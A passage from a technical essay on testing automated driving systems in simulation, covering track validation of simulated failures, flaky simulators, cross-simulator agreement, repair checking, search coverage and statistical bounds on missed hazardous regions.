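The sceptics have so far accepted that the failure exists, but a search in a simulator shows only that a model of the vehicle fails in a model of traffic. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, checked such failures with a real car.

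The researchers equipped a Lincoln saloon with the driving software Apollo 3.5 and built a digital copy of a test site in Concord, California. In their scenario, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and walks on. The parameters are when the pedestrian starts, how far they walk before hesitating and how long they hesitate. A run counts as unsafe if the centre of the car comes within 2.5 m of the pedestrian. The front bumper is 2.1 m from the centre, so a pedestrian directly in front of the car at the 2.5 m limit would be 0.4 m from the bumper.

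About 2 per cent of 1,294 simulated tests were unsafe. Fremont and colleagues chose seven cases and ran them on the track 23 times in total, with a dummy on a motorised platform as the pedestrian.

| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Safe, with safe cases all around | 2 | 5 | 0 |

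Of the eight runs that the simulator predicted to be unsafe, five (62.5 per cent) were unsafe on the track, including one in which the car hit the dummy. Of the 15 that it predicted to be safe, 14 (93.3 per cent) were safe. If the predictions had been unrelated to the track results, at least five of the six unsafe runs would have been among those eight less than 1 per cent of the time. This assumes that the runs are independent, which is doubtful for repeats of the same case.

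The 62.5 per cent comes from only eight runs, so its 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from 24 to 91 per cent, again assuming independence. But showing that a failure exists doesn't require a precise share. The two simulated failures each occurred at least once in four attempts on the track, so both were real.

The track runs also support the sceptics. In one case that was safe in simulation, the simulated car stayed at least 5.85 m from the pedestrian, but the real car once came within 1.94 m on the track. In another case, the smallest distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 m over five track runs. Some of this variation arose because an operator had to start the pedestrian dummy by hand at the end of a countdown.

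To find out how much of the mismatch between simulation and track was due to the simulator, Fremont and colleagues took the pedestrian's actual timing from four track runs and re-simulated each run five times. They compared the paths by their largest deviation, counting a metre and a second equally. The simulated paths differed from the real ones by 5 to 11 on average, and from each other by 1 to 4. The researchers concluded that the simulation was not yet accurate enough to guarantee anything about the real car.

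The same unsafe case also failed for different reasons in different runs. In one, Apollo did not detect the pedestrian dummy for at least a second, and the car hit it. In another, the planner kept switching between yielding and overtaking. Wu and colleagues treat a whole region as having one cause, but here a single point had two apparent causes.

Track tests are too slow to check a whole region. Eight people needed half a day to set up the scenario and another half day for around 25 runs. Fremont and colleagues left out a second group of simulated failures, in which the pedestrian starts late, because those were harder to reproduce with their equipment. So a track test can confirm a few points, and engineers have to rely on the simulator for the rest.

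### Tests that change their result

Some simulators give different results when the same test is repeated. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran the same tests ten times each on five combinations of simulator and driving system. They call a test flaky if it passes in some runs and fails in others. On the requirement most affected, the share of flaky tests ranged from 1 per cent in the most stable combination, which tested only lane keeping on an empty road, to 74 per cent in the least stable.

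A search that runs each test once can miss failures in flaky tests. With Pylot, Amini and colleagues found that in 66 of 1,000 tests the vehicle came too close to another vehicle in at least one of ten runs. With a single run per test, they found 19 such tests, so a test that could fail did so about 29 per cent of the time on average.

Chance can make one hazardous region look like several. Suppose a search tests 100 variants inside a region, and the vehicle has a 30 per cent probability of failing in each. Running each variant once will produce about 30 failures scattered among about 70 safe results. A clustering algorithm might group those failures into several small islands, separated by gaps that are due only to chance.

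In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin ran each of 220 benchmark scenarios ten times in the CARLA simulator. The number or type of violations varied between runs in 43.6 per cent of the scenarios. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, this happened in only three of 1,000 scenarios, although with a different driving system and easier traffic. In almost all the CARLA scenarios, the runs diverged within the first few simulation steps, which suggests that the cause is how the simulator sets up the scene.

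One of the unstable scenarios is a motorway cut-in, which had six different outcomes in ten runs. In one run, the other car accelerated past the automated vehicle and cut in, causing a crash severe enough to stop the automated vehicle. In another, the other car changed lane while still behind, the two collided at a lower relative speed, and the automated vehicle finished its route. Both runs show that a collision can happen, but they would lead to very different estimates of its severity.

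Amini and colleagues advise against discarding flaky tests as simulator errors. They watched recordings of 40 flaky tests, and only one showed something physically impossible, with the streets disappearing and the vehicle no longer on the ground. In 11 others, vehicles behaved erratically, for example by turning in circles. In the remaining 28, the runs differed in ordinary ways, such as whether the vehicle stopped in time. A real car also meets slightly different conditions each time, so a failure in three runs out of ten may reflect a real defect. Engineers should report it as three out of ten, and they still need to find out whether the fault lies in the vehicle or the simulator.

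### Checking a failure in a second simulator

Running a scenario in another simulator is cheaper than running it on a test track. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020) describes a search for failures of a pedestrian detection system in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. The search revealed weaknesses in the detection system in both simulators, and the paper recommends including several simulators in test plans. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) explains that simulators are combined because a result should be more reliable when two of them agree on it than when they disagree.

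A simplified calculation shows how much agreement between simulators could help. Suppose 5 per cent of variants are hazardous in reality, and a simulator reports a failure in 80 per cent of those and in 5 per cent of the safe ones. A reported failure is then real 46 per cent of the time. If a second simulator of the same quality also reports it, and the two make their errors independently, the figure rises to 93 per cent. If both always make the same errors, for example because both model the road as dry, it stays at 46 per cent.

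The evidence from real comparisons is encouraging but indirect. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) reports that two simulators together predicted the failures of a small-scale vehicle's digital twin better than either did alone, but the digital twin is itself a simulation.

Simulators agree much less often when they differ in their level of detail. For Autoware Mini, Sorokin and colleagues compared CARLA, where the driving software must detect obstacles from simulated laser scans, with a simple simulator that gives the software the exact positions of all obstacles and calculates the car's motion with a basic formula. The two simulators gave the same verdict in 78.5 per cent of the scenarios. For a second driving system, FrenetiX, a different pair of simulators gave the same verdict in 62.3 per cent.

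Nearly all of the agreement in these figures concerns safe runs. Of the scenarios that failed in at least one simulator, only 4 per cent failed in both for one driving system and 7 per cent for the other, calculated from the precision and recall that Sorokin and colleagues give. The same figures imply that the simple simulators produced more false alarms than misses, although Sorokin and colleagues write that most of the errors were missed failures.

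The most striking example is the cut-in scenario, where six searches in the simple simulator ran 3,675 tests and found no failure that held up in CARLA. Six searches in CARLA found 772 failures in 1,920 tests. Engineers with only the simple simulator would have had no valid evidence of the hazard.

SimFusion, the tool that Sorokin and colleagues built, uses these disagreements to decide where to run each test.

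1. Before the search, it runs a sample of scenarios in both simulators and records where they agree.
2. It trains a classifier to predict agreement from the scenario's parameters.
3. During the search, it runs a scenario in the simple simulator if the classifier's estimated probability of agreement is above 0.8, and in the detailed one otherwise.

On average, the tool found 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as a search in the detailed simulator alone, with 31 per cent fewer runs in that simulator. This makes it good at finding counterexamples, but its safe results are less trustworthy. Sorokin and colleagues took a sample of the tests that had passed in the simple simulator and reran them in the detailed one, where 20 per cent failed in the pedestrian scenario and 16 per cent in the FrenetiX scenario.

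Engineers should not dismiss a failure just because a second simulator does not reproduce it. If a vehicle fails when given simulated laser scans but not when given the exact positions of objects, the cause may be its perception, which the simpler simulator bypasses. The failure may also come from unrealistic laser scans, which engineers can check only by comparing the scans with real sensor data.

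### What ISO/PAS 34506 qualifies

Until 2026, no internationally agreed method existed for judging whether a simulator is trustworthy enough for such tests. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* reports that ISO has issued one, ISO/PAS 34506:2026. It sets out how to qualify a virtual test environment, or show that its results are suitable as safety evidence. The standard can support an application for approval under UN Regulation No. 185 but does not replace the Regulation's requirements.

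The qualification has three levels: how well the environment performs, how its makers developed it and how engineers use it. For the cut-in, engineers might ask whether simulated braking distances match measured ones, whether the makers tested each new version of the simulator, and whether anyone has checked it at the relevant gaps and speeds. A simulator that reproduces ordinary car-following may be unsuitable for simulating a car that cuts in 30 m ahead at a much lower speed.

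Qualifying a simulator makes it more likely that a failure found in it is real. It cannot confirm a particular region, because a simulator can be accurate in most of a parameter space and wrong in one small part. A failure search is especially likely to end up in such a part because it looks for hazardous runs, including those that are hazardous only because of simulator error. For example, an engineer might find a simulator accurate at 49 of 50 random points, then find that most of a hazardous region lies around the other point.

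Qualification also does not show whether the search missed other regions, how common the failures are in traffic, or what caused them. Because it concerns the simulator, it does not show that a repair to the vehicle has worked either.

### After the repair

Engineers normally try to fix a failure once they have confirmed it. Suppose they respond to the late braking in Wu and colleagues' cut-in scenario by adding a rule that detects a cut-in from the other car's sideways speed.

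The new rule may shrink the region to the shortest gaps, where no braking could help. It may also move the region to slower lane changes. A car that takes three seconds to change lane moves sideways more slowly than one that takes two, so the rule might handle quick lane changes well but respond to slow ones too late. The rule could also create a new hazardous region by making the vehicle brake for cars that only drift within their lane. That could cause a crash with a vehicle behind, which a scenario with only two cars cannot show.

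All the earlier results describe the old software. They still have some value, particularly if the change affects only one module. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher's post to a system safety mailing list, mentions methods for taking account of a change in the car when arguing from its past driving, but says strong claims remain hard to prove. The old map of a region suggests where to test first, but engineers can no longer treat it as a map of the vehicle's current failures.

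The most natural way to check a repair is to rerun the cases that failed. If they still fail, the repair did not work, but there are several reasons for caution even if they pass.

Engineers may have adjusted the repair until it passed exactly the cases they were testing it on. To guard against this, they can set aside some of the region's failures before starting work and use them only for the final check, which then shows whether the repair works for variants that did not influence it.

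Flaky tests can also make a useless repair look successful. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) notes that regression testing depends on tests that behave the same way each time. A case that fails in 30 per cent of runs has a 70 per cent chance of passing the next run even if the repair did nothing. Nine passes in a row would then happen only 4 per cent of the time, so they are much better evidence that the repair worked. Engineers can rerun the old software as often as the new for comparison. If the old version now passes half of the cases that it failed during the search, the new version must pass considerably more than half to show an improvement.

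Passing the cases that once failed provides no evidence about failures elsewhere. In *The Fly Fix Fly Antipattern*, Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) criticise the practice of operating a vehicle, fixing each failure and continuing until failures stop. They say that this practice typically assumes, unrealistically, that fixes introduce no new faults, and that making a life-critical system dependable enough this way would take an infeasible amount of driving.

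The problem is worst when a vehicle has many rare faults. Suppose it has 1,000, and each causes one failure in 10 million km. Together they cause one failure every 10,000 km. In 100,000 km of testing, engineers would see about ten failures, almost certainly from ten different faults. If they fixed all ten perfectly, 990 faults would remain, and the failure rate would fall by only 1 per cent. A search in simulation finds faults faster than driving does, but it most easily finds faults with large regions and may miss many with small regions.

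Companies that sell simulation sometimes promise more. Parallel Domain's *The Failure Flywheel* offers "Deterministic Confidence" once new software can handle the original failure and thousands of generated variations. The same page also makes the narrower claim that a particular weakness is gone, and thousands of variations are much better evidence for that than a single case. But if all of them are variations of one failure, they leave the rest of the parameter space untested.

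A new search covers that space. It should start from new random points and train a new surrogate on the repaired software, because the old surrogate would direct the tests to where the old software failed. Sorokin and colleagues' searches took between 2.5 and 6 hours each, so repeating one after an important software change is practical, at least for a single scenario. Their searches differed greatly from one another, which is a reason to run several.

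Running both versions on the same randomly chosen variants also helps. Suppose the old software fails in 70 of 1,000 variants and the new software fails in 20. If all 20 are among the original 70, the region has probably shrunk. If the old software handled 15 of the 20, the repair has probably created a new problem, even though total failures fell by more than two thirds. Engineers should rerun those 15 several times to rule out flaky results.

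How much debugging improves safety is still a research question. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the fundamental open problems of scenario-based testing, along with when to stop testing and how simulator quality affects safety claims. The paper's models show that neither scenario-based testing nor test driving is better in all conditions.

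### Where the sceptics go too far

The sceptics are right that a region alone doesn't show how likely a failure is or what causes it, but they tend to understate the usefulness of a confirmed counterexample. One confirmed collision that was reasonably foreseeable and preventable is enough to show that the vehicle does not meet UN Regulation No. 157, and engineers can start on a repair, even if nobody knows how often the collision would happen.

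A region is also better evidence of a real failure than a single point. Suppose a simulator's errors have the same effect as changing the gap by up to 2 m. Those errors could easily have caused a failure that disappears when the gap changes by 1 m. But if the vehicle fails at every tested gap from 32 to 48 m, most of those failures would remain after a 2 m shift. This argument doesn't hold if the simulator has a large error that affects the whole region, such as brakes that are too weak, so engineers should still check a few points by other means. Fremont and colleagues' results suggest choosing some points deep inside the region, some near its edge and some well outside it.

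Under the strict logic of falsification, a search that finds nothing is also just as uninformative after ten million tests as after ten. Corso and colleagues argue instead that if no failures turn up, confidence in the system's safety grows with more sampling. Others can judge how much only if the engineers record the software version, the simulator, the parameter ranges, how they chose the tests and how often they repeated each one. It also helps to run the same search, with the same budget, on the unrepaired software, because if the search misses the old region there, finding nothing in the new version means little.

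## Whether the search found every hazardous region in the scenario

A search that finds one hazardous region may have missed others. This does not affect the sceptics' conclusion that the vehicle can fail, because one region is enough to prove it, but it does affect any stronger conclusion. A missed region may have a different cause, so repairing the known fault would not remove it. The estimated probability of failure would also leave it out, and the manufacturer would declare that part of the parameter space safe.

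One scenario can easily contain several hazardous regions. *LAMBDA* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a situation in which the car ahead of the automated vehicle brakes suddenly. The vehicle can hit that car, or it can swerve and collide with another car behind it. The two accidents occur at different parameter values, so a search that finds one may never try the values that produce the other.

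### How a search overlooks a region

To measure how much a search has missed, researchers need a problem with a known answer. They train a simple model on the search's results, let it label a fine grid of points as hazardous or safe, and compare the labels with the truth. Recall is the share of truly hazardous points that the model labels hazardous. Precision is the share of points labelled hazardous that really are. The F2 score combines them:

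F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

The F2 score gives recall more weight than precision, because missing a hazard is worse than raising a false alarm. A model that raises no false alarms can still score 0.9 while missing 12 per cent of the hazardous points.

The later cut-in method developed from a search algorithm called LAMBDA. Wu and colleagues tested LAMBDA on a mathematical function of two parameters with four equally high peaks, one near each corner. Points above a threshold count as hazardous, so each peak forms a hazardous region that fills about 0.1 per cent of the space. After 1,500 tests, LAMBDA had covered all four regions, with an F2 score above 0.95. Its predecessor, LaMCTS, had found only one, and its score stayed at about 0.25. Two other adaptive methods, a genetic algorithm and a form of Bayesian optimisation, had found two.

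LaMCTS got stuck because it divides the space into subspaces and gives an exploration bonus to those with few tests, whatever their size. As it splits a promising area into smaller and smaller pieces, a tiny piece with six tests gets the same bonus as a huge subspace with six tests. LAMBDA bases the bonus on the density of tests instead, so the huge subspace gets a larger bonus.

Random testing needed about 50,000 tests to reach the same F2 score as LAMBDA. About 4,500 would have been enough to hit all four regions at least once with 95 per cent probability, so most of the tests served to outline the regions. Finding a region therefore takes far fewer tests than mapping it, and may be enough for a safety argument to establish that a hazard exists.

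Researchers are still developing searches that spread tests more widely across a scenario. *DiCriTest* (2025) describes one that steers new tests towards subspaces that have none, and also explores the neighbours of subspaces where a large share of tests were critical. *Diverse Safety-Critical Scenario Generation for Automated Vehicles* (2026) presents a method that looks for several critical scenarios with different angle-based features.

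### When the cut-in search stopped

An algorithm also needs a rule for when to stop. Many searches simply run until they have used up a fixed budget, which depends on someone's guess about how many tests are enough. For the cut-in, Wu and colleagues divided the parameter space into equal cells and stopped the search when two conditions held:

- At least 80 per cent of the cells contained a test.
- A surrogate model predicted the outcomes of held-back tests with an F2 score of at least 0.9.

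The main surrogate learns from every finished test, which leaves none to check it with. For the check, Wu and colleagues therefore held back one test from each occupied cell and trained a second surrogate on the rest. Taking one test per cell spreads the held-back tests fairly evenly, even though the search concentrates on failures. They checked the conditions after 500 runs and then every 250, and both first held at 2,750.

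Wu and colleagues then compared the search with a full grid of 27,000 simulated cut-ins, with thirty values for each parameter. The F2 score on the held-back tests had passed 0.9 several times while predictions for the grid were still poor, and only the 80 per cent condition had kept the search going. By the time the search stopped, the F2 score on the grid had also reached 0.9.

The grid is good evidence that the search missed no large hazardous region. Its points are 2.8 m, 0.34 m/s and 0.03 seconds apart, so a second region would have to be very small or thin to fit between them. But the grid took almost ten times as many runs as the search, and engineers who can run such a grid hardly need the search. Without one, they must rely on a stopping rule that Wu and colleagues checked in one scenario with one driving system.

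### What the stopping rule leaves open

The rule allows the search to stop with a fifth of the cells empty. If the grid has ten divisions per parameter, that is up to 200 of its 1,000 cells. The box between the two published cut-ins has the volume of 71 cells, so a second hazardous region of that size could lie entirely in the empty cells if they are next to each other. They may well be, because the search avoids areas where its early tests looked safe.

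An occupied cell can also contain failures that the search missed. With ten divisions, a cell covers 8 m of gap, 1 m/s of speed and 0.1 seconds of lane-change duration, and a single safe test is enough to count it as occupied. Such cells rest on the assumption that every situation in a cell triggers the same faulty behaviour, which Hawkins and Alexander (2019) call a uniformity hypothesis in *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*.

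The F2 condition does not close these gaps, because the search chose the tests that the score depends on. If the search ran no tests in a hazardous region, the surrogate will probably predict that the region is safe. No held-back test will reveal the error, so the score can still be perfect. A high score therefore shows only that the surrogate has learned the regions the search found, which is probably why the score passed 0.9 so early.

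Hawkins and Alexander's experiment also gives a reason not to measure hazards found by the number of cells filled. They planted seven faults in the software of a simple simulated car and sorted road maps into 216 cells according to three distances, such as the distance from the car's start to its destination. One method, which ran a map only if its cell was still empty, filled about 80 per cent of the cells, while random testing with the same computing time filled 36 per cent, but both methods found all seven faults. In a further experiment, differences in the share of cells filled explained only 17 per cent of the variation in how often runs revealed a fault.

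The faults in that study were easy to find, and about a third of runs had an accident even without a planted fault, so the experiment had little chance of showing an advantage for either method. Hawkins and Alexander expect coverage to help more with mature software. Zhao and colleagues, who argue for a statistical foundation for scenario-based testing, object to coverage on principle. They write that dividing continuous parameters into cells is arbitrary and that the probability of a crash remains unknown even with 100 per cent coverage.

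### How accurately the search outlined the region

A search can also find a region but get its boundaries wrong. Wu and colleagues measure this error with two scores that compare the boxes their method draws with the true regions, which are also described as boxes.

The accuracy of percentage identification (API) is the average of the fraction of the true region's volume that the found box covers and the fraction of the found box's volume that is truly hazardous. With several true regions, API is averaged over all of them. Suppose a vehicle fails at gaps of 30 to 50 m and the search reports 32 to 50 m. The reported range covers 90 per cent of the true one and contains no safe gaps, so API is 0.95.

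The accuracy of distribution identification (ADI) measures position. It is 1 minus a fraction, which is the distance between the two centres divided by the distance from the true centre to a corner of the true box. In the example, the centres are 1 m apart and the true range extends 10 m from its centre, so ADI is 0.9.

| | Two-parameter function | Cut-in | Four-parameter function |
|---|---|---|---|
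| API (volume) | 0.965 | 0.911 | 0.845 |
| ADI (position) | 0.993 | 0.911 | 0.980 |

An older method, which clusters the failures with normal distributions, scored only 0.626 and 0.593 on the cut-in when given the same test results. So how engineers construct a region from its points can matter as much as the search.

ADI is harder to interpret for the cut-in because the published formula adds distances measured in metres, metres per second and seconds. The gap dominates the result unless the parameters are first put on a common scale. For the box between the two published cases, an error in lane-change duration of half the box's width would lower ADI by only about 0.05.

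The API is lower in four dimensions because the errors in each parameter compound. Wu and colleagues report that their boxes covered more than 90 per cent of the true range in each parameter. A box that covers 90 per cent of the range in each of four parameters contains 0.9⁴, or 66 per cent, of the volume. With ten parameters, it would contain 35 per cent.

Wu and colleagues consider the lower score acceptable for this reason, but the missing volume matters to a safety claim whatever its cause. If a found box lies entirely inside the true region, an API of 0.845 means the box leaves out 31 per cent of the region. The same calculation gives 18 per cent for the cut-in. A manufacturer that treated everything outside the box as safe would count the failures in the missing part as safe.

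### Searches that do no better than random testing

Many test tools use a type of search that is poorly suited to finding whole regions. It optimizes for several goals at once, such as bringing the vehicle as close as possible to a pedestrian and making it as fast as possible at that moment. One test dominates another if it does better on at least one goal and no worse on the others. The search is designed to find the Pareto front, which is the set of tests that no other test dominates.

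Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024), in *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?*, give a geometric argument against using Pareto-based searches to cover failures. If a failure is any test below a certain distance to the pedestrian and above a certain vehicle speed, the failures fill an area on a plot of distance against speed. The Pareto front is a curve along the edge of that area, where the vehicle can pass closer only by going slower. The better the search works, the more its tests gather on this curve, which cannot cover the whole area. The same limit applies with three goals, where the front is a surface and the failures fill a volume.

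This argument concerns where a search ends up, but a search also finds failures on the way there. Sorokin and colleagues therefore ran experiments and counted every failure each search found. They tested an automated parking system with a pedestrian who steps out from behind an obstacle. They varied the speeds of the vehicle and the pedestrian and when the pedestrian starts to walk. To approximate the true regions, they ran 15,625 tests on a regular grid, which took about 43 hours. For each search, they then averaged the distance from each failing grid point to the nearest failure the search had found. A low average means the search covered the regions well.

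The table compares random testing with a genetic algorithm, a version of that algorithm with extra measures to diversify its tests, and an algorithm modelled on swarms. Each search had 2,000 tests, and the results are averages over ten searches for three definitions of failure.

| Definition of failure | Failing share of grid | Random | Genetic | Genetic, diversified | Swarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
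| Loose | 3.6% | 0.073 | 0.231 | 0.153 | 0.106 |
| Medium | 0.6% | 0.171 | 0.338 | 0.243 | 0.326 |
| Strict | 0.4% | 0.272 | 0.438 | 0.313 | 0.451 |

Random testing has the lowest distance in every row, though under the strict definition chance could explain its lead over the two genetic algorithms. In one set of searches with the loose definition, the genetic algorithm found 429 failures that lay close together, while random testing found only 89, spread across the region. Engineers who judged the searches by the number of failures would have picked the one that covered less of the region.

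The results were similar for a neural network that recognises handwritten digits. Across both systems, diversification narrowed the genetic algorithm's gap to random testing by 52.1 per cent on average, but did not close it. The Pareto-based searches still found individual failures faster, so they remain useful for engineers who want a counterexample.

### Why random testing failed in four dimensions

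Wu and colleagues found the opposite in their four-parameter test. Their search reached an F2 score of 0.962 after 30,000 tests, while random testing scored 0.029 and found too few hazardous points to outline any region. The test used an artificial function with four regions, not a driving scenario. The search ran for a fixed number of tests because its stopping rule needs pictures of vehicle paths.

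The size of the regions explains most of the difference. Multiplying the hazardous share by the number of tests gives the number of failures that random testing should find.

| Problem | Hazardous share | Random tests | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, loose definition | 26.6% | 1,000 | 266 |
| Parking, loose definition | 3.6% | 2,000 | 71 |
| Parking, strict definition | 0.4% | 2,000 | 8 |
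| Four-parameter function | 0.00415% | 30,000 | 1.2 |

Random testing gives a fair picture of a region when it finds 71 failures scattered across it, but it must miss most of the regions when it finds only one or two failures for four of them. The formula that Wu and colleagues publish implies a hazardous share three times the one they state, but even that would give fewer than four failures. In the parking results, random testing likewise loses its clear lead as the regions shrink.

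The algorithms also differ. The search by Wu and colleagues rewards thinly tested areas and does not aim for a Pareto front, so Sorokin and colleagues' argument does not apply to it. This kind of adaptive search works better than random testing when hazardous variants are rare, as they should be in a vehicle that is nearly ready for the road. But random tests also let engineers calculate what the tests rule out.

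### What random tests can rule out

Suppose engineers have found one region and then run 2,750 new tests at random points, with every point in the parameter space equally likely. None of the tests outside the known region fails. If other hazardous variants fill a share v of the space, the probability that all the tests miss them is

(1 − v)^2750

This is below 5 per cent if v is more than 0.109 per cent. The engineers can therefore claim at 95 per cent confidence that the hazardous variants they have overlooked together fill less than about 0.11 per cent of the space. In the cut-in scenario, that is at most the volume of a box measuring 8.7 m by 1 m/s by 0.1 seconds.

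The 2,750 runs of the actual cut-in search do not support this claim, because the search used earlier results to choose most of them. If 2,500 of the runs had clustered around the known region and only 250 had been random, the limit would be 1.2 per cent, eleven times as high. Engineers can avoid this problem by reserving some runs for random tests before the search begins and choosing those test points without looking at any results.

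The limit is also weaker when the same test can give different results from run to run. For example, if the vehicle fails in only 30 per cent of runs inside the overlooked region, the limit rises from 0.11 to 0.36 per cent.

The number of random tests needed to find a region that fills a given share of the parameter space does not depend on the number of parameters. But when there are many parameters, a region that spans a sizeable part of each one's range can fill very little of the space. With three parameters, a region that spans a fifth of every range fills 0.8 per cent of the space, and about 370 random tests would find it with 95 per cent probability. With six parameters, such a region fills 0.0064 per cent, and finding it with the same probability would take about 47,000 tests.

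A limit on volume is also not a limit on risk, since the overlooked variants may be common in traffic. If engineers draw the tests as often as the variants occur on the road, the same formula limits the probability of failure instead. Zhao and colleagues use it to calculate how much risk remains after testing. They assume that the vehicle has one failure region with probability q, and that engineers repair it perfectly if any of t tests lands in it. The average probability of failure that remains is

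q(1 − q)^t

If a hazardous region has probability q, the average risk it leaves undetected after 2,750 tests is at most 0.013 per cent, reached when q is about 0.036 per cent. Testing will probably reveal a much more likely region, and a much less likely one adds little risk. The maximum is still more than one failure in 10,000 cut-ins, which may be far too many for a vehicle that encounters a cut-in every few kilometres.

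Adaptive searches can use a stopping rule based on the risk of having missed something. *Selecting Critical Scenarios of DER Adoption in Distribution Grids Using Bayesian Optimization* (2025) applies such a rule to power networks, where planners want to know which patterns of new equipment, such as solar panels, would cause trouble. The search stops when an approximate upper bound on the probability of having missed a critical scenario falls below a tolerance that the user sets. The bound comes from the surrogate model that guides the search, so it is only as reliable as that model's predictions in untested areas.

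### How a missed region distorts an estimated risk

Missing a hazardous region does the most harm when engineers estimate the probability of failure by importance sampling, which makes failures more frequent in the tests and then weights them to correct for the higher frequency. If the search missed a region, the estimate can be much too low and still appear precise.

Suppose a vehicle fails in two regions, one containing 1 in 10,000 cut-ins and the other 9 in 10,000, so the true probability of failure is 0.1 per cent. A search finds only the rarer region. Engineers then run 1,000 tests, 990 of them inside the known region and 10 spread over the rest of the space in proportion to real traffic. The chance that any of these ten tests hits the other region is 0.9 per cent. If they all miss it, the weighted estimate is 0.01 per cent, a tenth of the true risk. The usual formula puts the standard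 error at only 0.3 per cent of the estimate, because all 990 tests in the known region gave the same result.

In theory, the method is still right on average, because over many repetitions the rare, huge overestimates balance the common underestimates. If one of the ten tests hits the second region, its weight of about 100 raises the estimate to about 10 per cent, a hundred times the true risk. But engineers normally do this calculation once, and 99 times out of 100 they would underestimate the risk.

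Drawing a tenth of the tests from real traffic keeps every weight at or below 10, but with 100 such tests the engineers would still miss the second region 91 per cent of the time.

Arief, Huang and colleagues (2021) prove in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* that this can happen even in a very simple case. A failure occurs when a normally distributed quantity passes either an upper limit far above its average or a lower limit far below it, and the engineers sample only around the upper limit. For example, suppose the limits are 4 standard deviations above the average and 3 below. Lower failures are then 43 times as likely as upper ones, but the samples centre on the upper limit, 7 standard deviations from the lower one, so they practically never reach it. The estimate therefore includes only about 2 per cent of the true risk. Arief and colleagues show that as the limits move further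 from the average, the true error grows exponentially, while the error that engineers can calculate from their samples grows much more slowly.

Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) explain in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* that when a search misses part of the failure region, the results look the same as if the region were smaller. Running more tests from the same distribution is therefore unlikely to reveal the missed part unless the number of tests is enormous.

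Common methods can make this error. Arief and colleagues tried the cross-entropy method with a single normal distribution on an example with two important areas of failure. It found only one area and underestimated the probability by about half, yet its apparent relative error was mostly below 5 per cent. A staged method gave an estimate that was 30 to 40 per cent too low. A cross-entropy search with two normal distributions performed well, but engineers would have to know that two were enough. Zhao, Lam and colleagues used the cross-entropy method for their lane changes, and Norden and colleagues used a staged method for OpenPilot. Their estimates may be correct, but a small reported error would not rule out a missed region.

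### An upper bound that allows for missed regions

Arief and colleagues' method, Deep-PrAE, calculates an upper bound on the probability of failure instead of estimating the probability itself. It treats every variant as hazardous unless test results support calling it safe.

1. Any search for rare failures supplies a first set of hazardous and safe tests.
2. Each safe test also clears all variants that are less extreme in every parameter.
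3. A neural network learns to separate hazardous from safe variants. The method then shifts the network's threshold until everything it calls safe lies within the cleared part of the space.
4. Importance sampling estimates the probability of everything else. It samples around the most likely point in each part of the remaining space, so that it does not concentrate on one part and miss the others.

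When the first search runs few tests, it clears little of the space, so the bound is high. Missing a hazardous region therefore makes the vehicle look less safe, whereas in ordinary importance sampling it has the opposite effect.

Arief and colleagues applied the method to a simulated vehicle that uses the Intelligent Driver Model to follow a human driver for 60 seconds. The human driver's acceleration changes at random every four seconds, which gives 15 parameters. For one setting of the vehicle, about 1,000 simulations and 400 seconds of computing were enough to assess whether the crash probability was below one in 100 million. They estimate that plain random sampling would have taken 3.7 months.

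The bound depends on the second step, which is valid only if making a hazardous variant more extreme never makes it safe. Arief and colleagues call this property orthogonal monotonicity. It seems plausible for a cut-in, where a shorter gap and a slower car should both increase the danger. If the vehicle can cope with a car that cuts in 40 m ahead and is 8 m/s slower, it should also cope with one that cuts in 60 m ahead and is 5 m/s slower.

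A single threshold in the software can break the rule. The vehicle in the earlier example waits two seconds instead of one when the speed difference is below 5 m/s. With a gap of 10 m, it avoids a car that is 6 m/s slower, because it needs only 9 m, but hits one that is 4.8 m/s slower, because it then needs 11.5 m. Deep-PrAE would treat the second variant as safe because of the first result, so the upper bound could be too low. For lane-change duration, it is unclear which end of the range is more extreme, since a quick lane change leaves less time to react but a slow one may be harder to recognise.

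The method also requires knowing how often each variant occurs. The first paper assumes normal distributions, and the longer one extends the theory to most distributions whose extreme values become rare at least exponentially fast. This condition includes exponential distributions but excludes Pareto distributions. Zhao, Lam and colleagues found that both fitted their recorded lane changes almost equally well, so traffic data may not show whether the guarantee applies.

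Arief and colleagues say their car-following example is only close to monotonic, so the bound is not strictly guaranteed even there. For problems that are clearly not monotonic, they suggest training a model to translate the parameters into new ones that make the problem monotonic, but they have not yet shown that this works.

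## Hazards that the scenario's parameters cannot express

Even a search that found every hazardous region in the cut-in scenario would cover only the three parameters it varied: the gap, the other car's speed and the duration of the lane change. An ADS also meets hazards that no combination of those values describes. More tests in the same parameter space cannot reveal these hazards, so engineers need other ways to find them, or at least to estimate how often they will occur.

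### What the cut-in scenario leaves out

A scenario can miss hazards when one of its values is fixed. Wu and colleagues fixed the automated vehicle's speed at 30 m/s, so the other car was never more than 10 m/s slower. If the automated vehicle drove at 130 km/h (36 m/s), the difference could be 16 m/s, and their map contains no such case.

Every lane change also started after three seconds. The map usually still includes the gap that an earlier lane change would leave, because at constant speeds a lane change after one second leaves the same gap as one after three seconds from further away. But in every run, the ADS had three seconds to track the other car before that car moved over. No variant covers a car that emerges from behind a lorry and cuts in at once, which gives the ADS less time.

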